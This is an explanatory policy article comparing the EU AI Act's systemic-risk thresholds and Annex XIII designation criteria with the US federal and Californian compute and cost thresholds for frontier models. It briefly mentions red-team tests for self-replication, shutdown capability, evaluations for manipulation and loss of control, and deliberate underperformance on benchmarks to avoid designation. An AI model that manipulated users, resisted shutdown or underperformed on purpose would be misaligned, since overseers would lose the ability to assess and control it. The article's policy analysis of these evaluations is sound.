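# EU systemic-risk criteria compared with US and California frontier-model thresholds

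## The two compute thresholds of 2023: 10^26 in the United States and 10^25 in the EU

Governments that want to regulate only the most powerful AI models need a way to identify them. Since 2023, the US federal government, the European Union and California have each drafted a test that starts with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The US federal and Californian texts use 10^26, which is ten times as high, and the two Californian bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, add a financial test.

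| Instrument | Date | Training compute | Second criterion | What crossing the line triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | 30 October 2023 | Over 10^26; over 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | Reports to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| AI Act (EU) | Political deal December 2023; in force 1 August 2024 | Over 10^25 | The European Commission can also designate models below the line | Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force; these duties apply since 2 August 2025; the Commission has the number under review |
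| SB 1047 (California) | 2024 | Over 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, incident reports | Never law; Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | September 2025 | Over 10^26 | Developer revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties | Transparency and incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |

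The American threshold came first. President Biden signed his order while EU negotiators were still arguing over how the AI Act should treat general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier-model rules, the order's threshold became a benchmark for those negotiators and is still the reference point for most American state bills. SB 1047 used the same threshold and paired it with the $100 million cost test (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The EU negotiators chose a lower threshold and attached heavier duties to it.

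### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers care about what a model can do and use training compute as a proxy for it, as the preamble to the AI Act acknowledges. *Recital 111*, on the European Commission's site, says that a model presents systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models on record. It also says that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only once it is on the market and people are using it. A regulator who waited for that evidence would always act too late. Training compute is available much sooner, and it is a tolerable approximation because models with more parameters and more training data have generally been more capable.

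Providers can tell before training ends that a model will cross the compute threshold, because large training runs require them to allocate computing resources in advance. *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, links the notification procedure to this planning. Providers must therefore notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks after the model meets the requirement or after it becomes known that it will.

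The usual estimate needs only two inputs:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments into which developers split the training text). The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Computing the network's prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

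Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which the company released in July 2024, is a convenient case because Meta published both inputs. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its researchers put the model at 405 billion parameters and the training data at 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The researchers report the same total, which is nearly four times the EU threshold and less than two fifths of the American one. By the same formula, the model passed 10^25 after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through its training, and would have needed about 41 trillion to reach 10^26. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data would have used about 6.6 × 10^24, below both thresholds.

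The 6ND formula can show that a model is far above or below a threshold, but it is less reliable close to one. It describes a single main training run of a network that uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those N has to be the number of active parameters. The EU text also counts "cumulative" computation, which under the preamble includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data as well as the main run. A provider whose 6ND estimate was 9 × 10^24 therefore could not safely conclude from that figure alone that its model was below the EU threshold.

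### What the American order required

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make demands on private industry for national defence. The section gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these mostly in qualitative terms, as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could after easy modification, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

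A company cannot easily tell from such a definition whether it has to report, and section 4.2(b) supplied interim numbers. The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, was to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the Secretary defined them, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The word "integer" matters slightly, because without it a developer could have argued that a training run in integer arithmetic did not count. The EU's text refers only to floating-point operations.

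For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the order set a threshold of 10^23, a thousandth of the general one. These specialised models can be far smaller than a chatbot and still be relevant to the biological weapons risks the order addressed.

The order also set a threshold for hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, whether or not it had been used for training. A cluster qualified if its machines were in one data centre, were connected by a network of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Because this capacity is a rate, it cannot be compared directly with the 10^26 and 10^25 thresholds, which count total operations. A cluster running at that peak would complete 10^26 operations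 in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. At the 40% of peak that a well-run training job might reach, it would take about a month, so the hardware threshold covered clusters that could produce a reportable model in weeks.

Crossing the compute line brought a duty to inform. Companies had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training activities, with the physical and cyber protections around them;
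- who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, and any measures taken in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any testing they had done on a few named dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not set a standard that the results had to meet, and it gave the Commerce Department no power to hold back a release.

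A further provision, section 4.2(c), directed the Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. In the interim, the provision covered a model only if its training both used more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster of the kind just described.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), he directed his officials to draw up an AI Action Plan instead. His order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary framework with no compute threshold. A model is a "covered frontier model" if the director of the National Security Agency determines from classified benchmarks that its cyber capabilities cross a threshold. Developers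 may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners.

Measuring capability directly avoids the weaknesses of a proxy, but outsiders cannot check this measurement. The White House finalized the framework in August 2026 without publishing it, as CBS News reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the range of models it covers as unknown. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only, since the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's models ten days after the president signed the order. He considers Biden's rules for AI and cloud companies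 small in comparison. His reading of the politics is partisan, but the text of the 2023 order supports his narrower point about it, because it required model developers only to provide information.

### What the EU presumption brings with it

The EU's compute threshold creates a presumption that the provider can rebut, whereas under the American order the number was decisive by itself. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with appropriate technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission designates it. Under paragraph 2, a model is presumed to have those capabilities if the cumulative computation used for its training is greater than 10^25 floating-point operations.

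Paragraph 3 obliges the Commission to amend the thresholds when technical developments, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware, make that necessary. The Commission would do this by delegated act, which changes details of an EU law without a full new legislative procedure. Biden had given his Commerce Secretary a comparable power, so neither number was meant to be permanent. A footnote in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a summary for providers, describes the 10^25 threshold as "currently under review".

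The same summary also gives a lower threshold from the Commission's guidelines, under which a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose once its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP. The American threshold for biological models is the same number but has a different purpose. Above the EU threshold, a provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These baseline duties apply to many companies that are far from the frontier.

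Above 10^25, the provider must notify the Commission, and *Article 55* of the EU AI Act adds four further duties. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. It must assess and mitigate Union-level systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A provider can show compliance by following an approved code of practice or by demonstrating adequate alternative means, which the Commission assesses.

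The two thresholds differ by a factor of ten and also in the duties they trigger, and the second difference is probably the larger one for a company's compliance staff. A developer who crossed 10^26 under the US order had to tell the government what it was doing and what its tests had found. A developer who crosses 10^25 in the EU has to run tests, reduce the risks they reveal, and keep doing so under a supervisor. The training compute of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would not have triggered a report under the US order, but in the EU it brings the presumption of systemic risk and the full set of Article 55 duties.

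### What the numbers cost in 2024

In March 2024 Jack Clark, who co-founded the AI developer Anthropic, translated both thresholds into money. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, assumed that a company rents Nvidia H100 chips, then the newest generation, at a bulk price of $2 per chip-hour. In a low-precision number format called FP8 such a chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. Real training runs lose much of that to communication and waiting, so he took 40% of it:

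2 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^14 operations per second, or 2.88 × 10^18 per hour

Dividing 10^26 by the hourly figure gives 34.7 million chip-hours, which cost about $69 million at $2 each. Clark then multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs, cluster failures and other mishaps, and arrived at $104 million. The figures for 10^25 are a tenth as large. The table below shows his two results, along with estimates made by the same method for the US biological threshold and Llama 3.1 405B.

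| Training compute (FLOP) | H100 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost after the 1.5 multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 (US line for biological models) | 34,700 | $69,000 | $104,000 |
| 10^25 (EU line) | 3.47 million | $6.9 million | $10.4 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 13.2 million | $26 million | $40 million |
| 10^26 (US line) | 34.7 million | $69 million | $104 million |

These are rental costs for one training run, excluding salaries, data and earlier experiments, and they depend on the assumptions used. The most optimistic assumption is FP8 precision. In the more common 16-bit format, an H100 runs at about half the speed, which would double every dollar figure in the table. Clark's check with the older A100 chip, at 16-bit precision, 60% efficiency and $0.80 an hour, gave $119 million for 10^26, with no allowance for mishaps. A training run at the US threshold therefore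 cost somewhere between $100 million and $200 million at 2024 prices, and one at the EU threshold cost a tenth of that.

Clark predicted from this that the EU would end up regulating "far more companies/AI systems than it anticipated". He reasoned that very few companies in the United States had probably spent $100 million on a single training run, while many companies, including European ones, had spent more than $10 million. He guessed that the French company Mistral had spent more than $10 million on its Mistral Large model. Because such systems are hard to assess, he added, governments in both the EU and the United States would need to hire people able to interpret the test results.

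Clark was not a neutral observer, because Anthropic trains the kind of models both thresholds targeted. His arithmetic is correct, but his inference from prices to the number of companies is weaker because it relied on his impression of what others were spending. He also described both regimes as built around intensive testing, which fits Article 55 better than it fits the reporting duties in Biden's order.

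His two chip calculations give another reason, which he did not state, to expect the EU threshold to cover more companies. The same 10^26 operations cost $119 million on the older A100 and $69 million on the newer H100. On his assumptions, the whole saving comes from the FP8 format, which the A100 does not support. At 16-bit precision, the H100 run would cost about $139 million. A developer who can train in FP8 still pays less for the same number of operations, and whenever that price falls, more companies can afford to cross a fixed threshold.

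## How the EU can reach models below its threshold: Annex XIII and designation

A model can gain millions of users, or become powerful through unusually good data, without an exceptional amount of training compute. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools or lets it work through a task in steps.

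Article 51(1) of the AI Act places a model in the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. It also includes a model if the Commission decides, after considering the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Commission can make this decision, called designation, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office.

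The 10^25 FLOP threshold applies only to the capability route, where it creates a presumption. In law, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that matched the world's best models would qualify without any decision by the Commission. In practice, its provider would have no duty to report it, and the Commission would have to learn of it from the AI Office's monitoring or from the panel. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) recognise only two events that oblige a provider to notify, until the Commission adopts a delegated act with further benchmarks or indicators: crossing the compute threshold, and making a large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. For now, designation is therefore the only practical way to reach models below the threshold.

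Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a similar use of compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute is the best available first filter because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. But they consider it an imperfect proxy for risk. They say regulators should use it to select models for notification and closer assessment, and that the results of that assessment should inform the choice of safeguards. They find the existing US and EU rules largely consistent with this approach. That is a fair description of the EU's rules, since a provider above the threshold has to evaluate its model before it can know which risks to mitigate. However, a compute threshold misses risky models below it, and Heim and Koessler also recommend complementing compute with other metrics. Annex XIII is the EU's list of such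 metrics.

### The seven criteria

Annex XIII, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists seven criteria that the Commission "shall take into account". Five concern what a model can do or the resources used to build it, and two concern how many people and businesses it reaches.

| Point | Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | Capability, indirectly |
| (b) | Quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens | Capability, indirectly |
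| (c) | Training compute in FLOP, or a combination of other variables such as estimated cost, time or energy consumption | Capability, indirectly |
| (d) | Types of input and output, such as text to image; the state-of-the-art thresholds for each type; specific types such as biological sequences | Capability, by kind of model |
| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including the number of tasks without additional training, adaptability to new tasks, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Capability, directly |
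| (f) | High impact on the internal market due to reach, with a presumption at 10,000 registered business users established in the EU | Reach |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users | Reach |

The first three criteria overlap, since anyone who knows two of the quantities can estimate the third with the 6ND formula. They also add data quality, which an operation count does not capture and which is one of the main reasons a small model can outperform a larger one. The alternative measures in point (c) are also new, and they help a regulator assess a model whose developer has not disclosed its compute, since outsiders can sometimes estimate a budget or an electricity bill.

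Point (d) mentions biological sequences, for which the 2023 US executive order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations. The EU criterion has no numerical threshold, and it probably covers fewer models because only general-purpose models can be classified as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines exclude models that perform only a narrow set of tasks, such as predicting the weather, from the general-purpose class even at 10^24 FLOP. A model that only predicts protein structures would presumably be excluded too.

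Point (e) is the only criterion in Annex XIII that directly concerns performance. The European Commission states on its AI Act help site that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" when it designates the kind of model that underlies AI agents.

Reaching the 10,000 figure in point (f) creates a presumption about one criterion, that the model has a high impact on the market. The Commission must still weigh that criterion with the others and take a decision, so the figure is not a second threshold alongside 10^25. Point (f) counts business users to whom the provider has "made available" the model. Read literally, that could include every business customer of a cloud platform that offers the model, whether or not they use it. Point (g), on end-users, has no figure.

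The Act can be read either way on whether reach alone is enough. Article 51(1) covers models with capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the leading models, and Recital 111 includes models with either high-impact capabilities or a significant market impact due to their reach. Yet the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which suggests that a popular but mediocre model cannot pose one. The Court of Justice would have to settle this if a provider challenged a designation based on user numbers.

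Annex XIII sets no weights for its criteria and no minimum score. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria, so the Commission could designate a model that scores low on several of them. This lets the Commission respond to kinds of model that nobody foresaw in 2023, but a provider cannot calculate in advance whether its model is at risk of designation. The Commission may specify and update the criteria by delegated act.

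### What counts towards the threshold

Whether designation is a concern for a provider depends first on whether its model is below 10^25, which depends on how compute is counted. The July 2025 guidelines do not bind providers, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under their general rule, a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

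The total includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, even data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. If a developer merges existing models or starts from existing weights, the compute that went into those weights also counts.

Several large items stay out of the total:

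- synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and red-teaming, which only diagnose the model;
- exploratory research and failed experiments from which only the staff learned something;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during training;
- the training of a parent model used in distillation, in which developers train a (usually smaller) model to imitate another.

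The EU needs a second route mainly because a distilled model's compute total excludes the compute used to train its parent. The parent's training compute is often far larger, and the distilled model can inherit much of the parent's ability. Recital 111 also limits the count to activities before deployment, so the total excludes the extra compute a deployed model uses when it reasons for longer to produce better answers.

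Providers can use the 6ND formula or work from their hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

In this formula N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that peak in actual use. Take 10,000 H100 chips running for 24 days (about 2.07 million seconds) at half of a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second:

10,000 × (2.07 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP

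That run would just exceed the threshold. All operations count equally regardless of numerical precision, so training in a lower-precision format does not reduce the total. The guidelines accept a reported estimate if the true figure is within 30% of it. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU threshold. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. A company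 that cannot determine a very large model's training compute therefore faces a stricter limit than one that can.

A company that crosses the one-third compute threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties itself. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. It expects few modifications to qualify at present and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking. When the original provider continues to train its own model, the added compute counts toward the same model's total, and no new model is created.

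### From notification to reassessment

The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure, which begins with the provider's notification, due within two weeks. The guidelines tell providers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts, so that they know in time whether they must notify. The notification gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how the provider estimated it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's life.

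With the notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the provider, which should supply benchmark results, or forecasts if training has not finished. The Commission also strongly advises including details such as architecture, data processing and expected tool use. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, which is likely to be harder the further the model is above 10^25. Safeguards do not help rebut the presumption because, in the Commission's view, a dangerous model with good protections is still a model with systemic risk, though its provider can use those protections to meet its duties under Article 55.

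A provider's arguments against classification do not suspend its duties, which apply from the moment the model meets the condition. The Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response before rejecting the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. The Commission can also still designate the model later under Annex XIII.

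The Commission can designate a model on two grounds. The first is the overall assessment under Annex XIII, in which case the duties start when the provider learns of the decision. The second is a failure to notify, in which case the duties date back to when the model met the condition and the provider also risks a fine. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider below the threshold has no duty to report itself, so someone has to notice the model before the Commission can designate it. Under Recital 113, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, the panel's alerts supplement the AI Office's own monitoring.

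The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk, so a provider loses them when its open model is designated.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII must wait at least six months before asking for reassessment. Its request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. This is stricter than the procedure above 10^25, where the provider can make its case at the outset. The wait is also long, because a model's rank among its competitors may fall within six months. The Commission does not treat "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level, so a provider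 could reasonably cite newer and stronger models as a new reason.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and other confidential information. The list must cover all such models, including those that qualified by crossing the compute threshold.

### Turning the criteria into measurements

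To apply Annex XIII consistently, the Commission would need agreed ways to measure reach and capability. Its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, convened 15 outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025 and published six of their studies. The European Commission (2025) reports that this work informed its July guidelines. The studies express their authors' opinions, and the Commission has not adopted their methods.

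Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who reads an AI-written article, because counting such readers would put nearly every internet user within reach of every major model. Röttger and colleagues focus on the cumulative harm from bias. A slight political slant may hardly matter in one conversation, but it could shift public debate if millions of people meet it every day. They expect such harms to be less severe than the catastrophes feared from frontier capabilities, but consider it almost certain that these harms are already occurring.

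Under one proposal, every company offering a model to many users would report monthly how many people sent it more than a set number of requests. For chat interfaces, the company would count registered users, or IP addresses where users do not register. For programming interfaces (APIs), it would count customer accounts. One account may belong to an app with a million users, so the app's operator would report those users separately. The regulator would add up the figures for each model. Public substitutes such as download counts or search traffic are poor measures of use, and surveys fail because most people know that they use ChatGPT but not which model answers them.

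Röttger and colleagues suggest that reach might become relevant only when it affects millions of users. Annex XIII sets its presumption at 10,000 business users, and the figures are hard to compare because one business may have a single employee using the model or fifty thousand. They could not calibrate their own trigger because hardly any public data exist on users per model in the EU. Their method also requires monthly reports, and they left open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand them. The draft code of practice they examined concentrates on dangers from frontier capabilities, so some of the duties that follow from the systemic-risk label, such as protecting model weights, would do little about bias.

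To measure capability, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines several benchmarks into one score and compares it with a reference model's score. The paper tests 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice knowledge questions), GPQA-diamond (questions that can take an expert over half an hour), the hardest level of the MATH test, and HumanEval (programming). It weights the benchmarks using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. The weights are 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH and 1.98 for HumanEval. A model's score is the weighted sum of its four results, minus 5.25.

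This combination accounted for 69% of the variation between models. As an illustration they drew the line at OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.714 | 0.449 | 0.603 | 0.823 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.99 |
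| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.732 | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.829 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.499 | 0.071 | 0.265 | 0.226 | −2.66 |

Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the EU's threshold compute of 10^25 FLOP but fell below the illustrative benchmark line. Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored above it. By the 6ND formula, a model with 72 billion parameters reaches the EU threshold only after training on about 23 trillion tokens, 50% more than Meta used for Llama. On these figures, a benchmark test would cover Qwen but not Llama, while a compute test would cover Llama but possibly not Qwen.

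Hobbhahn and colleagues call the exercise a mock example with known failures. For example, DeepSeek-R1 came third from last because it kept running out of its token allowance before it submitted an answer. They chose GPT-4o arbitrarily and thought that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. The ranking was fairly stable when they removed any one benchmark, but benchmarks stop distinguishing between models as scores approach the maximum, so they recommend revising the tests and the threshold every six months. To save money, a provider would run MMLU-Pro first and skip the other tests if its model scored below, say, 65%.

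Providers would also have a reason to score badly on purpose. The paper predicts that commercial reputation would deter most of them. It proposes that the regulator's result override the provider's if the regulator got substantially better performance by the same method.

High scores on general tests do not show whether a model will help with a cyberattack or deceive its user. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, therefore proposes adding tests of specific harmful behaviour. Models would first undergo cheap capability tests and an initial check for manipulation and loss of control. Those that crossed a capability threshold or were destined for high-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, would then undergo the expensive safety tests. He says cybersecurity tests are fairly mature, while those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early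 stage. The proposal also fits Annex XIII imperfectly, because point (e) refers to evaluations "of capabilities" and a tendency to cause harm is not a capability.

### How far the Commission has used the power

The Commission has been able to designate models since 2 August 2025, and to enforce the rules for general-purpose models with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that the EU adopted in July 2026, appears not to have changed Articles 51 and 52, since the Commission's consolidated text shows no amendments to either.

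No official designation appears to be on the public record as of early December 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page for companies, explains how to submit notifications and requests for reassessment through a secure platform. It contains no list of models with systemic risk and mentions no designation. Providers may well have notified the Commission of models above 10^25 without this becoming public.

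The Commission also gave work on the designation criteria a lower priority for 2026, according to an internal document that Bertuzzi (2026) reported on for the regulatory news service MLex in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. It chose to concentrate on procedural rules for general-purpose models, regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) and the AI Office's market surveillance.

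Despite the lower priority, the Commission can still designate models, because Annex XIII applies as it stands and requires no delegated act. But the lower priority makes a first designation harder to defend. The Commission would have to justify how it weighed seven criteria that have no set weights, without a published method, for a model whose compute its own guidelines place below the threshold, and probably against a provider with good lawyers. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP could still be designated, but its provider has no published test to apply to it.

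## California's money tests: training cost in SB 1047 and company revenue in SB 53

An AI company in the EU cannot rule out designation in advance, because Annex XIII sets no minimum score. California's lawmakers preferred tests that a company could check for itself. State Senator Scott Wiener's two frontier-model bills both kept the 10^26-operation threshold from Biden's order and added a monetary one. SB 1047 (2024) based it on the cost of training the model, and SB 53 (2025) bases it on the developer's annual revenue.

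### What SB 1047 covered

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to "covered models". A model could become one in two ways:

- a developer trained it with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and that computing cost more than $100 million;
- a developer fine-tuned an existing covered model, meaning that it trained the model further on new data, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

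The developer had to estimate the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, excluding salaries and data. A company that owned its chips could not avoid the law by citing low internal costs, and a later fall in prices did not exempt a model. Both dollar amounts were to rise with inflation from 2026.

SB 1047 would have imposed heavier duties on developers of these models than the reporting Biden's order required. Before training, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year.

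A company that crossed the fine-tuning threshold became the developer of a new covered model, while smaller changes were meant to leave the original developer responsible. In *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that the original developer could guarantee safety against retraining up to that threshold. It cited a leaked figure of 13 trillion training tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4, and OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples. The committee estimated that those examples contain about 200,000 tokens, which is one part in 65 million of GPT-4's training. The fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25, by contrast, is 30% of 10^26.

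### The performance test that California dropped

Early drafts also covered some models below the compute threshold. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that April, the bill included any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks. A later draft specified that the comparison was with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations "in 2024".

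This test resembles the EU's test of equivalence to the leading models, except that the EU's reference point rises as those models improve. California's would have stayed at the 2024 level. As algorithms improved, smaller training runs would have reached that level, so the law would have covered cheaper models each year.

A coalition letter from the software trade association SIIA (2024) called the bill's standards vague and impractical, citing the performance test as an example. Critics also feared that the test would eventually catch small developers, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. On 20 May, Wiener (2024) said in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that he was considering a new definition so that startups and academics would know they faced no new requirements. The California Legislature's 5 June draft removed the performance test and added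 the $100 million cost test.

That draft still had an exemption similar to the EU's rebuttal procedure. A developer could claim this "limited duty exemption" if it could provide reasonable assurance that its model had no hazardous capability, for example because it was no more capable than a model that clearly had none. The Assembly committee's amendments later in June removed the exemption. After that, compute and cost alone determined whether a newly trained model was covered.

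### Why the cost test would have taken over

In mid-2024 the two tests were almost equivalent. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $100 million, close to Clark's estimate of $104 million. But a covered model had to exceed both limits, so the higher one decided, and the amount of compute that $100 million buys grows as prices fall:

compute at the cost limit = $100 million ÷ price per operation

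| Market price of 10^26 operations | Compute that $100 million buys | Effective threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| $100 million | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $50 million | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |
| $25 million | 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 |

The prices of $139 million for 16-bit training and $69 million for FP8 training come from Clark's method, assuming H100 chips and leaving out his allowance for mishaps. A company that could train in FP8 may therefore have faced a threshold above 10^26 operations from the start. The inflation adjustment would have raised the threshold a little further.

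In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that "the 10^26 requirement is dead". He supported the bill but objected that its coverage would now shrink over time, whereas under the earlier draft it would have grown. Still, he expected little practical harm as long as the largest models cost far more than $100 million, because a developer spending that sum in 2026 would be training a model weaker than others that already existed.

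From 2027, the Government Operations Agency was to update SB 1047's two compute thresholds every year, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models, but it could not change the dollar amounts. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* pointed out a consequence of the final text. Once $100 million bought more than 10^26 operations, lowering the compute threshold would have added no models, so the agency could only have narrowed the law. In June, the Assembly committee had already noted that the legislature itself might have to change the cost limit if models trained with 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and proved dangerous.

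For fine-tuning, the compute threshold was the stricter test at first. By Clark's method, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million in 2024, so prices would have had to halve before the $10 million minimum excluded any model that met the compute threshold.

### The dispute over the thresholds

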